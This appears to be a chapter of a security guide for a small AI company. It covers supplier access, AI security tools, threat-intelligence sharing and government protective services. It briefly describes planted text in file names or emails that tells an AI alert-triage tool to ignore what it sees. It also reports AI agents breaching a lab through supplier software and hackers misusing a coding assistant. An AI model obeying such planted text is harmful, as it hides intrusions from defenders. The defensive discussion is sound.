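A firm with access to hundreds of customers' systems is a more valuable target for an intelligence service than most of those customers. Two Chinese operations used such firms in different ways.

In Operation Cloud Hopper, hackers targeted managed service providers, the companies that run other companies' computer systems. They sent phishing emails to providers' staff, installed malware and stole administrators' passwords. These let them enter customers' networks through the connections the providers used for routine maintenance. They then copied files out through the provider, where the traffic looked normal. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with the campaign, which it said had affected clients in at least 12 countries. It alleged that the men had acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters later identified eight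 large providers the hackers had entered. The attribution is fairly strong, since several allied governments supported it, but China denied it and no court has tried the two men.

Hackers used a single stolen key to break into the US Treasury in December 2024. The key protected BeyondTrust's cloud service, which lets support staff control users' computers remotely. Anyone with the key could override the service's security and access Treasury workstations. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers, and Bloomberg later reported that the hackers had reached more than 400 Treasury computers. The Treasury told Congress that the files they accessed were unclassified and that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In January 2025, it sanctioned a Shanghai-based man over the breach. China denied involvement.

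The Treasury could have lost those files even with perfect passwords. BeyondTrust noticed suspicious activity on December 2 but, according to the Treasury, didn't alert the department until December 8. An attacker would have ample time to copy a small company's model in those six days.

A supplier's own staff can also misuse their access. Tom's Hardware reported that in spring 2026 a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their job to access Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. This was unauthorised use of the model, which is less serious than copying its weights.

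### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the software suppliers or the flaws.

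Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that customer conversations, source code and model weights were never exposed. It also disputed the 12-hour figure. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its tests. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

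Each company had something to gain from its own version. Cathedral was a few months old, was valued at $1.4 billion and was selling its services to at least three federal agencies. Anthropic sold shares to the public less than four weeks later. But neither disputes that the agents got in through a supplier's software. If Anthropic is right about the failed days, the case is even stronger evidence that suppliers were the weaker point. The word "some" also suggests that part of the activity went unnoticed, though Anthropic's monitoring is probably much better than anything Pellwood can buy.

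This wasn't a state operation, and the agents stopped well short of the weights. A small company should worry more about the Slack messages and transcripts, because its researchers discuss their methods in similar software. A thief might get the training recipe there without going near the weights cluster. Pellwood's six researchers should keep the recipe out of chat and turn off automatic transcripts in meetings about it.

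### Limiting what suppliers can reach

Pellwood can't make its suppliers secure, but it can decide how much an attacker gets by breaking into one.

Time limits help most with suppliers who make changes or repairs. An account that always works is open for 8,760 hours a year. If an engineer at Pellwood opens it only for the supplier's 40 two-hour sessions, it is open for 80 hours, less than 1% of the year. An attacker can wait for a session, but then has to work while someone may be watching. Each technician should also have a personal account with a physical security key, so that an attacker can't log in with a stolen shared password.

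A monitoring provider has to read logs all the time, so Pellwood should grant access to logs separately from control over machines. The provider can have permanent permission to read the logs, plus permission to disconnect laptops, but not to install programs or create accounts. If the provider's software can't work that way, Pellwood should ask other providers.

Pellwood should also send a record of every supplier's activity to a storage account that no supplier can change or delete. Otherwise, an intruder inside the monitoring provider could erase the evidence. One of the engineers should review the supplier sessions each week, which takes about half an hour.

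No supplier should have access to the weights, the training recipe or the key that signs the grid operators' updates. An investigator who needs to examine the weights cluster can work beside a Pellwood engineer who types the commands. This is slow, but Pellwood may need to do it only once in several years.

The engineers should also keep a one-page list of every supplier's accounts and keys, with instructions for turning each one off, and test those instructions twice a year. Each supplier's contract should require it to report a suspected break-in within 24 hours, without waiting to confirm it.

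### AI tools in place of staff

Software can now do some of the work of the 24 security people that RAND's SL3 guideline recommends. It is most useful for reviewing code. If Pellwood has 500,000 lines of code at ten tokens each, one full reading takes 5 million tokens, or $50 at an assumed $10 per million. A hundred readings by an AI agent would cost $5,000. Checking the results costs more. If the agent reports 300 possible flaws and an engineer spends an hour on each, the checking takes a twelfth of the two engineers' working year.

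Pellwood will mostly get AI for handling alerts through its monitoring provider. One of Expel's customers estimated in February 2026 that the service had cut alert noise by 80% to 90% and investigations from hours to minutes. Another, in October, rated its output's accuracy and reliability at about seven out of ten, and suspected that an automated system sat in front of analysts who might lack the promised expertise. Both reviews are weak evidence because they are anonymous and self-selected. Neither mentioned state intruders, whose faint traces a filter might discard as noise. An attacker can also plant text in a file name or an email that tells the AI to ignore what it sees. Analysts should therefore re-examine a random sample of the alerts the AI has closed.

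AI can also write patches. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic warns that AI is sharply shortening the time between a flaw appearing and a working attack on it, which makes monthly updates look slow. Pellwood could automate updates to laptops and test servers, but a person should still approve changes to the build server, because a bad patch there could reach an electricity grid operator's systems.

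AI tools bring their own security problems. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in November 2026. A security agent with access to everything could therefore do as much damage as a hacked contractor, so it should get the same narrow, temporary access as a contractor. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company also sees the code it reads. For work on the training recipe, Pellwood can run a downloadable model on its own machines and accept somewhat worse results.

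### Who can get the strongest models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Anthropic Won't Let You Run Mythos* (Shapira, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, puts the project's size at about 50 organisations and $100 million in credits. A company like Pellwood had little chance of joining.

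The rules changed repeatedly after that. In June the Trump administration shut down access to the next version, Mythos 5, and then let Anthropic restore it for a limited group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and allowed organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Pellwood's security suppliers may qualify for Mythos 5.2 even if Pellwood doesn't. Pellwood shouldn't make its patching depend on any one model that a government or developer can withdraw.

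The experts Axios interviewed in June thought most companies could manage without the strongest models. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said cheaper models already found plenty of bugs. The security company Aisle, using its own mix of models, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview had found one. That comparison doesn't account for how much effort went into each search or how serious the flaws were. Tom's Hardware also reports that older models find many of the same bugs, but more slowly.

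The case for doing without Mythos Preview is strongest for finding flaws in a company's own code. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in June and found that the model had become much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploiting flaws matters more to attackers. A small company will also benefit from Glasswing without joining if it promptly installs the updates that members produce. Moreover, only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability, according to Verizon figures quoted by Axios.

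States may still have models that small defenders don't, and could use them to find flaws that weaker models miss. Ordinary AI products are also useful to them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Pellwood's best protection against flaws it can't find is to expose less software to attackers, especially on the build server.

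### Advisers who sell what they recommend

Most people who advise small companies to hire specialists or buy AI tools earn money when companies follow that advice. Aisle sells bug-hunting, Venables is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, and Morgan Adamski, who told Axios that companies should concentrate on the basics, advises clients on security at PwC. Nearly every price in Pellwood's package comes from a seller.

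Irregular's position is unusual because it also helped to write the scale. The firm advertises in *Securing AI Model Weights* that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, and it audits laboratories that use the same security levels. Lahav and another author of the Gekker paper co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings. Participants ranked specifications for top-tier adversary testing second in cost-effectiveness, and Irregular sells this testing. A third author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose monitoring tools for AI agents match some of the paper's recommendations.

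Gekker and colleagues disclose all these interests, and RAND asked the paper's peer reviewers whether the method could have favoured the firms. Most vendors do less than that. So few people know how to protect model weights that excluding everyone with something to sell would leave hardly anyone to ask. But a small company can't commission a peer review before it signs a contract.

Pellwood can instead pay one firm to judge what it needs and buy the services from another. Its part-time security chief should declare any commissions in writing, and the contract should forbid new ones. A second opinion on the whole $419,000 package might take an independent consultant two days and cost about $3,900 at the British day rate for security consultancy.

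## Obtaining threat intelligence

A small company with two security engineers can't track foreign intelligence services itself, so it depends on what other organisations have learned about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Much of this threat intelligence is free, but the company usually has too little time to read it and too few records to check it against.

### Strategic, operational and tactical intelligence

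*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) is a RAND report on how government and AI developers could improve security together. It divides threat intelligence into three levels, each of which supports a different kind of decision.

| Level | Question | Example for an AI company | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Who wants what we have? | A foreign service has started collecting models that find flaws in industrial equipment | Founders, who decide whether to keep such a model |
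| Operational | How do they work? | A hacking group poses as staff of AI laboratories in emails to people who write about AI | Engineers, who warn colleagues and adjust defences |
| Tactical | What should we look for today? | The domain names from which the group sends its emails | The monitoring provider, which searches for them |

Tactical intelligence goes out of date fastest. The hackers can drop a domain name within a day, but they may keep posing as laboratory staff for a year, and the foreign service may stay interested for a decade. The two engineers made a strategic judgement when they chose OC4 as the attacker class for the systems of Pellwood's grid customers, and they had to make it without intelligence about who targets those customers.

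### Indicators of compromise and sharing markings

Most tactical intelligence consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker that software can search for. The common kinds are internet addresses, domain names and hashes (short fingerprints of files). If a warning lists a hostile domain, Pellwood's monitoring provider can search its records for any computer that contacted that domain.

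A match with a known attacker address or file hash doesn't prove a break-in, because an address that attackers used in March may belong to an innocent business by June. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence that a company is safe, since a state group can alter its files to change their hashes and use new addresses for every target. Descriptions of attackers' behaviour, such as an administrator's account copying whole folders at night, stay useful for longer, but searching for that behaviour takes more skill.

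Shared warnings often carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass the information on:

| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
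| Clear | Anyone |

The amber labels are awkward for a company that outsources its monitoring. Pellwood's provider is neither part of Pellwood nor its client, so Pellwood should ask the source's permission before forwarding an amber warning to the provider. It should also ask before pasting one into an AI tool that runs on another company's servers. People stop sharing confidential information with members who ignore the protocol, even though it isn't a law.

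### From a secret finding to a log search

Intelligence agencies often can't tell a company what they know without revealing how they know it. They can instead share a tearline, a summary that leaves out the secret source so that people without security clearances may read it. The name comes from the old practice of putting the summary below a line on the page, where a reader could tear it off.

Mitch and colleagues propose a loop for AI companies that would start with a tearline. If Pellwood took part, it might go like this:

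1. An intelligence agency intercepts a conversation about a phishing campaign against AI companies and writes a classified report.
2. An analyst writes the tearline, which describes the emails and lists four domain names but doesn't mention the conversation.
3. The agency sends the tearline to a single liaison agency, which passes it to AI companies' security teams.
4. Pellwood has its provider search for the four domains, then reports the result even if the search found nothing.
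5. The liaison agency combines the companies' answers, removes their names and sends the findings back to the intelligence agencies. Companies that found a match get more details.

Searches in step 4 that find no matches also help the analysts work out what the hackers want. If 50 companies search and the only three with matches all supply electricity firms, the hackers may be targeting the electricity sector.

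Deciding what is safe to release in a tearline takes time, and readers who don't know the source can't judge its reliability. Company staff with clearances could receive fuller briefings, but they couldn't repeat them to most of their colleagues. The loop is only a proposal, and it would depend on a liaison agency that has the companies' contact details and answers their questions.

### Channels open to a small company

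Outside government, a company can get intelligence from commercial vendors and industry groups. Firms in one sector exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and the one for information technology is IT-ISAC. The Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) are newer groups that deal only with AI. The prices of commercial feeds below come from *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), which collected 38 prices from public lists and vendors' quotes.

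| Channel | Members | Cost | Content | Can Pellwood join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial vendors | Customers whom the vendor accepts | $100,000 to $650,000 a year | Indicators, reports and answers to customers' questions | Yes, if it pays |
| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | Membership fee, on request | Members' warnings, analysis and discussion groups | Probably, as a software company |
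| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers of frontier models | Not relevant to Pellwood | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model abilities | No |
| CoSAI | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Published work is free | Good practice, threat models and open-source tools | It can use the work without joining |

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. The agreement would be the most relevant source of threat intelligence for an AI company, but Pellwood's 70-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier. Even for member companies, Gekker and colleagues see gaps in participation, in the depth of the security work and in the sharing of day-to-day operational information.

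CoSAI, whose founders and backers include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, publishes guides that can help Pellwood design the interface to its weights. The guides don't include warnings about new attacks, such as a phishing campaign, so IT-ISAC is a better source for those. IT-ISAC has groups for particular parts of the industry, such as data centres, and Mitch and colleagues suggest adding one for frontier developers. Pellwood should ask IT-ISAC what membership costs and whether a company of sixty people gets the same warnings as a large one.

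### What paid feeds add

Vendors' licences normally stop researchers from examining commercial feeds. Bouwman and colleagues gained access because one of them interned at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. They compared about 420,000 indicators the two vendors published between 2013 and 2018.

Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups. On average, only 2.5% of the file hashes, 2.8% of the internet addresses and 4.0% of the domain names for each group appeared in both feeds. If the two lists were equally long and the vendors collected them independently, a 4% overlap would mean that each vendor had found only about 8% of the domains. The real share could be higher or lower, because the vendors watch different customers and regions. Either way, a subscriber to one feed was missing most of what the other vendor knew.

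When an indicator appeared in both paid feeds, the slower vendor typically listed it more than a month after the faster one, though this finding is less certain because it rests on only 44 indicators. The four free feeds that the researchers checked contained less than 1% of the paid indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, also found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes.

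Customers mostly didn't mind the poor coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. The interviewees valued small, carefully chosen feeds that saved their analysts' time. One head of a security operations centre said a commercial source had negative value because checking its false alarms took so long. A manager at a Japanese research institute thought free sources were enough for a medium-sized company's operations centre. The interviews can't show how common these views are, and all 14 interviewees worked for organisations that had decided to pay.

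Pellwood shouldn't buy a leading feed. Even the cheapest would add almost a quarter to its $419,000 package of outside services. In 2018 a customer of one of the two vendors might have received about 100 reports a month, which would take 33 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Pellwood should instead ask its monitoring provider which feeds it uses and how quickly it searches old records for new indicators.

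### Evidence on communities and free sources

The evidence for sharing communities is somewhat better. One team lead at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that other firms in the sector often had information before the paid vendors did. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studied a large community that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic and published a list of harmful domains. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of all the listed domains when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community therefore contributed the most new information in its own speciality. An AI group might do the same for attacks on training clusters, although fake pandemic websites are much easier to spot than a state intruder.

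*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala et al., 2026) provides the newest evidence on free public sources. The study took 54 confirmed attacks on infrastructure between 2010 and 2024 and looked for public reports linked to each, such as an analysis of the same malware. Research by leading security vendors covered 42 of the attacks. Adding the US government's cyber alerts brought the total to 50, or 92.6%. Among reports published no later than the attack, vendor research typically came 24 days before it and the government alerts 32 days before.

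These numbers overstate how well the sources warn of attacks. The study included an attack only if at least one linked report had appeared by the day it happened, which leaves out attacks that came without public warning. It also counted reports published afterwards as coverage. Every attack in the study had visibly disrupted an organisation's work, which copying model weights does not do. The study is therefore a good guide to what Pellwood should read first, but not to how often it would get a warning.

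The researchers also checked 12 serious vulnerabilities and advisories that were not linked to any known attack. The US National Vulnerability Database had entries for 11 of them, so it is useful for deciding what to patch, but it contains little information about who is about to attack.

### Complaints about government information

Mitch and colleagues' interviewees sometimes found government information irrelevant or impossible to act on, and were confused by the number of agencies offering it. One industry expert said that agencies sent too much tactical data, which companies could often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. The footnotes for these complaints cite an interview on a single day in March 2025, so they may reflect one person's experience. Still, the expert has a point, because a company can buy lists of hostile addresses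 but can learn only from government agencies what a foreign state has told its spies to collect.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had made limited progress in improving information sharing during 2017 and 2018. Mitch and colleagues cite that report in warning that industry has made little use of some federal sharing platforms and that other platforms didn't improve the quality of the information.

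A survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, suggests how much companies relied on each source in 2019. Bouwman and colleagues report that about 44% of the security staff surveyed in North America and Britain mainly used purchased intelligence. Mitch and colleagues quote 17% for ISACs and similar groups and 15% to 18% for government programmes. The survey didn't measure how well each source helped stop attacks.

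### Government-backed sharing in December 2026

The Trump administration promised an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said there was no timeline for creating it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A draft memo was still circulating among agencies, and officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. By early December there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

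A different group started sooner, after the White House announced in July 2026 that AI developers and providers of essential services would share software flaws found by advanced AI systems and coordinate the repairs. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models take part, but that the White House cyber director didn't name the companies. Pellwood is neither a leading developer nor a provider of essential services. Its two grid customers might qualify, and Pellwood will benefit from any repairs to software it uses. The group deals with software flaws, so a company that wants to know who is trying to steal its models will need another source.

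Pellwood may find it easier to be heard by the government through ANCHOR-CI, the advisory council that succeeds CIPAC. The government had used CIPAC since 2006 to consult infrastructure operators, and its charter had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. Andersen said in February that the replacement would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place before. AI developers might fit that description, since AI isn't a designated infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to designate it as one, with CISA as the lead agency. An advisory council mainly discusses policy, so ANCHOR-CI is unlikely to give Pellwood lists of hostile domains.

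CISA's position has weakened. The White House left it out of its AI task force, and experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters story. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, says CISA has also been sending fewer alerts because of cuts in staff and money. The US alerts that did so well in Emeksiz and colleagues' study predate those cuts.

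### Liability, antitrust and the 2015 Act

Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about attacks. A log extract may contain customers' names, and a written account of a break-in may help customers who later sue. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors, so if two AI companies share information about a suspicious customer and both close the account, the customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott.

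The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks in the United States. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. They first have to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't require anyone to share or excuse a company that failed to protect its customers' data.

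The Act's wording fits some AI threats better than others. The internet address of someone who attacked Pellwood's build server is an ordinary indicator. The Act is less clear about a description of the questions that a suspected distiller asks, which is a problem for companies facing the copying campaigns that US agencies described in September. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation attacks.

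Congress has struggled to keep the Act in force. Its original term ended in September 2025, and since then it has depended on short extensions attached to spending bills and has lapsed several times. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't include his amendment on government pressure over online speech. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

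The current extension runs out on December 11, 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a spending bill House members introduced on December 8 would move the date to March 19, 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee next year, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a lasting renewal looks more likely in 2027.

Sharing would still be legal if the Act lapsed. Daniel hadn't seen much change among companies that already shared, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. Pellwood can have a lawyer approve a short template for technical indicators that excludes customer data and business plans, and check whether the Act is in force before sending anything beyond that.

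### Free-riding and the argument over a new body

Even with legal protection, a company may prefer to read others' warnings without writing any. Suppose Pellwood spends five hours describing an attack and saves 100 other members an hour each. The group gains 95 hours, but Pellwood loses five. If every member reasons this way, no warnings get written.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance among the priorities they considered. The paper suggests preventing free-riding by charging membership fees, expecting members to contribute, or making access depend on reporting incidents. A strict reporting rule could drive out small companies, which detect fewer attacks. Counting negative results as contributions would be fairer, since a company with two engineers can supply them every week.

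A new AI-ISAC would face the same problem, and IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues against creating one. Attackers use AI alongside phishing and custom malware, and there is no separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats and trusted channels to government, and it points out that agencies can already share what they know. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new body could compete with it for members and attention.

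The argument is convincing for attacks that use AI, which can hit any company. It is weaker for attacks on AI developers, such as model theft or poisoned training data. Gekker and colleagues say that existing channels weren't designed to pass details of such incidents between competing laboratories, and favour a dedicated organisation. A special group within IT-ISAC would be quicker to set up and wouldn't require small companies to pay for or monitor another membership. If members couldn't discuss model theft properly there, the case for a separate body would be stronger.

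### What two engineers can use in a week

A company can use this intelligence only if it has records to search. Suppose a warning arrives 45 days after hackers used a domain, which is plausible given the delays Bouwman and colleagues found. If Pellwood deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't tell whether anyone there contacted the domain at the time. Keeping a year of logs at 20 gigabytes a day takes 7.3 terabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $1,750 a year, much less than any commercial feed.

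Someone also has to do the searching. Pellwood's engineers have about 69 working hours a week between them, and could reasonably spend four on intelligence:

| Weekly task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Compare CISA's catalogue of flaws under active attack with a list of Pellwood's software | 30 |
| Read new government alerts and the public research of two or three security vendors | 60 |
| Send relevant indicators to the monitoring provider and read its results | 30 |
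| Search the records of the build server and the key server | 60 |
| Read IT-ISAC's messages or join a call | 45 |
| Report a finding or an empty search | 15 |

Pellwood's engineers can save time by skipping any warning that doesn't involve software Pellwood runs, customers like its own, or AI companies. If an alert describes an attack on a remote-access program that Pellwood doesn't use, an engineer can discard it in a minute. An alert about hackers tampering with software updates at a supplier to electricity firms is worth spending the whole afternoon on.

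The founders need to know whether any government seems more interested in what Pellwood holds, and the part-time security chief could write them one page on this every three months. That page could change the company's plans more than thousands of indicators could. For example, after reading it, the founders might move the unreleased model up to OC4 or delete it.

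## Getting protective services from governments

Several governments protect private companies directly, often for free. They block connections to known hostile sites, look for weak points in internet-facing systems, and run background checks on people who will handle secrets. Pellwood's two engineers would benefit from all of these services. But the American agencies that know most about foreign spies reserve most of their services for companies that supply the military.

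### Free services in the United States

The National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center protects the companies that supply the Defense Department, known as the "defense industrial base" (DIB). NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four free services: a filter called protective DNS, a search for weak points in the company's internet-facing systems, non-public threat intelligence and automated penetration testing.

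Protective DNS takes the least work. When a computer connects to a site by name, it first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, the domain name system (DNS). NSA's filter checks the name against commercial lists and the agency's own intelligence, and blocks the connection if the name appears in either. If a Pellwood employee opens a phishing attachment, the malware can't contact a listed domain for instructions. Malware that uses a new domain or an ordinary file-sharing site still gets through.

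A commercial filter at an assumed $3 per user per month would cost Pellwood $2,160 a year, so the free service saves little money. Its advantage is that the list draws on intelligence Pellwood can't buy.

To enrol, a company emails the center, which confirms that it qualifies. The company then signs a form, and a commercial provider helps set up the service. According to NSA, this can take less than 30 minutes. The partnerships run under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Alabama Small Business Development Center Network's *NSA Cybersecurity*, and companies don't have to report break-ins to the center in return. However, the company running the filter can see which sites staff look up, so it belongs on Pellwood's list of suppliers with access.

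The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs a separate programme for military suppliers. DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* describes a 24-hour hotline, analysis of suspicious files, a self-assessment tool and a system that automatically blocks threats. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports that members pay only for a digital certificate for exchanging encrypted email, which costs a few hundred dollars. DC3 also arranges for vetted researchers to look for flaws in suppliers' public systems. Suppliers can use this service without joining the main programme, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*.

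The director of DC3's information-sharing programme told Host that 95% of the programme's threat data was unique compared with commercial sources. This doesn't necessarily mean the data is useful, since Bouwman and colleagues found that two leading commercial feeds also had very little in common.

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, offers free vulnerability scanning to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. To enroll, a company signs a short agreement and lists its internet addresses. CISA then scans them regularly and sends a weekly report.

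| Agency | Who qualifies | How to apply | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Companies with an active defence contract or subcontract, or access to non-public defence information | Email, then a simple form | More than 1,000 companies |
| DC3 | Companies in the military supply chain that store or process sensitive unclassified information | Email, then a digital certificate | 1,300 companies in May 2026 |
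| CISA | Governments and critical infrastructure operators | Email, then a short agreement | About 7,800 infrastructure organisations by August 2024 |

The NSA official who gave the trade publication MeriTalk the agency's enrolment figure also said that the military has about 300,000 suppliers, so only about one in 300 had enrolled. She said that NSA had blocked 70 million malicious activities, an average of 70,000 per customer. That number doesn't measure how many break-ins the service prevented, because one infected laptop can look up the same hostile domain thousands of times a day. NSA reports that it has exposed and stopped state hacking attempts against its customers, but it gives no count or success rate.

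The American services were still available in the second half of 2026, but their future was somewhat uncertain. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that NSA would start dividing into five mission centers in October. That month, NSA's website still listed its services for defence suppliers (NSA, 2026). DC3 resumed admitting new companies in the spring after a short pause.

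CISA's position is weaker because it has lost funding and staff. A June 2026 executive order directed it to extend its tools to more infrastructure operators. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets, which left it unclear who would pay.

### AI companies without a defence contract

Many AI start-ups sell only to businesses and consumers, so they don't qualify for NSA's or DC3's services, however valuable their models are. The rules protect military information, which doesn't include a company's own secrets.

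CISA's services are easier to get. AI isn't an official infrastructure sector, but information technology is, so a software company can apply on that basis. Pellwood's two grid operators clearly qualify and should ask for scans of any system that Pellwood's software connects to.

The government has promised more help to the leading AI developers. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the NSA and several departments to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service lists information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support as possible forms of this help. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were also ordered to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

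On December 8, 2026, the NSA announced that it was helping AI laboratories defend against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The passages quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) don't cover which companies take part or how another could join, and Pellwood has no reason to expect an invitation.

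A small defence contract would let Pellwood apply to NSA for protective services immediately. For example, if a shipbuilder paid Pellwood $20,000 to make a warship's maintenance manuals searchable, Pellwood would qualify as a defence subcontractor. It could also join DC3's programme if the manuals contained sensitive unclassified information.

The contract would have to be worth doing for other reasons. Meeting the security requirements of defence work can cost far more than $20,000, and the manuals would give a foreign intelligence service a new reason to attack Pellwood. A company is also eligible for NSA's services only while it has an active contract.

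A company with no contract can still call the FBI, which has a coordinator for private companies in each field office. Pellwood's founders could arrange to meet the coordinator before anything happens, so that a researcher who gets a strange consulting offer from abroad knows whom to call. Nevo wants clearer procedures for reporting such offers and suggests that a few key people may eventually need special protection.

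### Secure Innovation and other European help

Britain has designed some of its security help for young technology companies, whether or not they sell to the military. Its "Secure Innovation" guidance comes from the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2023 the security services of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand adopted five shared principles based on it: know the threats, and secure the company's business environment, products, partnerships and growth.

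The advice on partnerships covers a risk that technical controls miss. A foreign intelligence service can pose as an investor, or use a real one, to request technical documents before deciding whether to invest, then withdraw and keep them. Pellwood can show early-stage investors test results and customer numbers, but hold back its training recipe, which even genuine investors rarely need, until it has checked who owns the fund.

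Founders in any country can read the guidance, and following it mostly takes time. But it can't detect or stop an intruder, and its advice is general. To provide more specific advice, the British government has paid most of the cost of short security reviews by consultants for small companies in fields such as AI. Schemes like this depend on annual budgets, so founders should check that applications are open before planning around one.

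The National Cyber Security Centre also runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts British organisations when its sources show suspicious activity involving their domains or internet addresses. Organisations don't need a defence contract to use it, so a British company of Pellwood's size could get alerts from a government cyber agency more easily than Pellwood can get them from NSA.

The Netherlands has a Business Desk for Economic Security, where companies can ask for free advice about foreign investors, partners and customers. A Dutch start-up could use it before accepting money from an unfamiliar fund. The desk doesn't monitor systems, so the start-up would still need to pay for intrusion detection.

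### What a security clearance adds to a background check

A government can investigate a job candidate much more thoroughly than a private employer can. For a US top-secret clearance, the candidate completes a long questionnaire, and investigators compare the answers with government records and interview people who know the candidate.

| Subject | Typical commercial check | Top-secret clearance |
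|---|---|---|
| Past jobs and education | Confirms the main claims | Also covers gaps, disputes and reasons for leaving |
| Crime | Searches courts and public databases | Also searches federal police and intelligence records |
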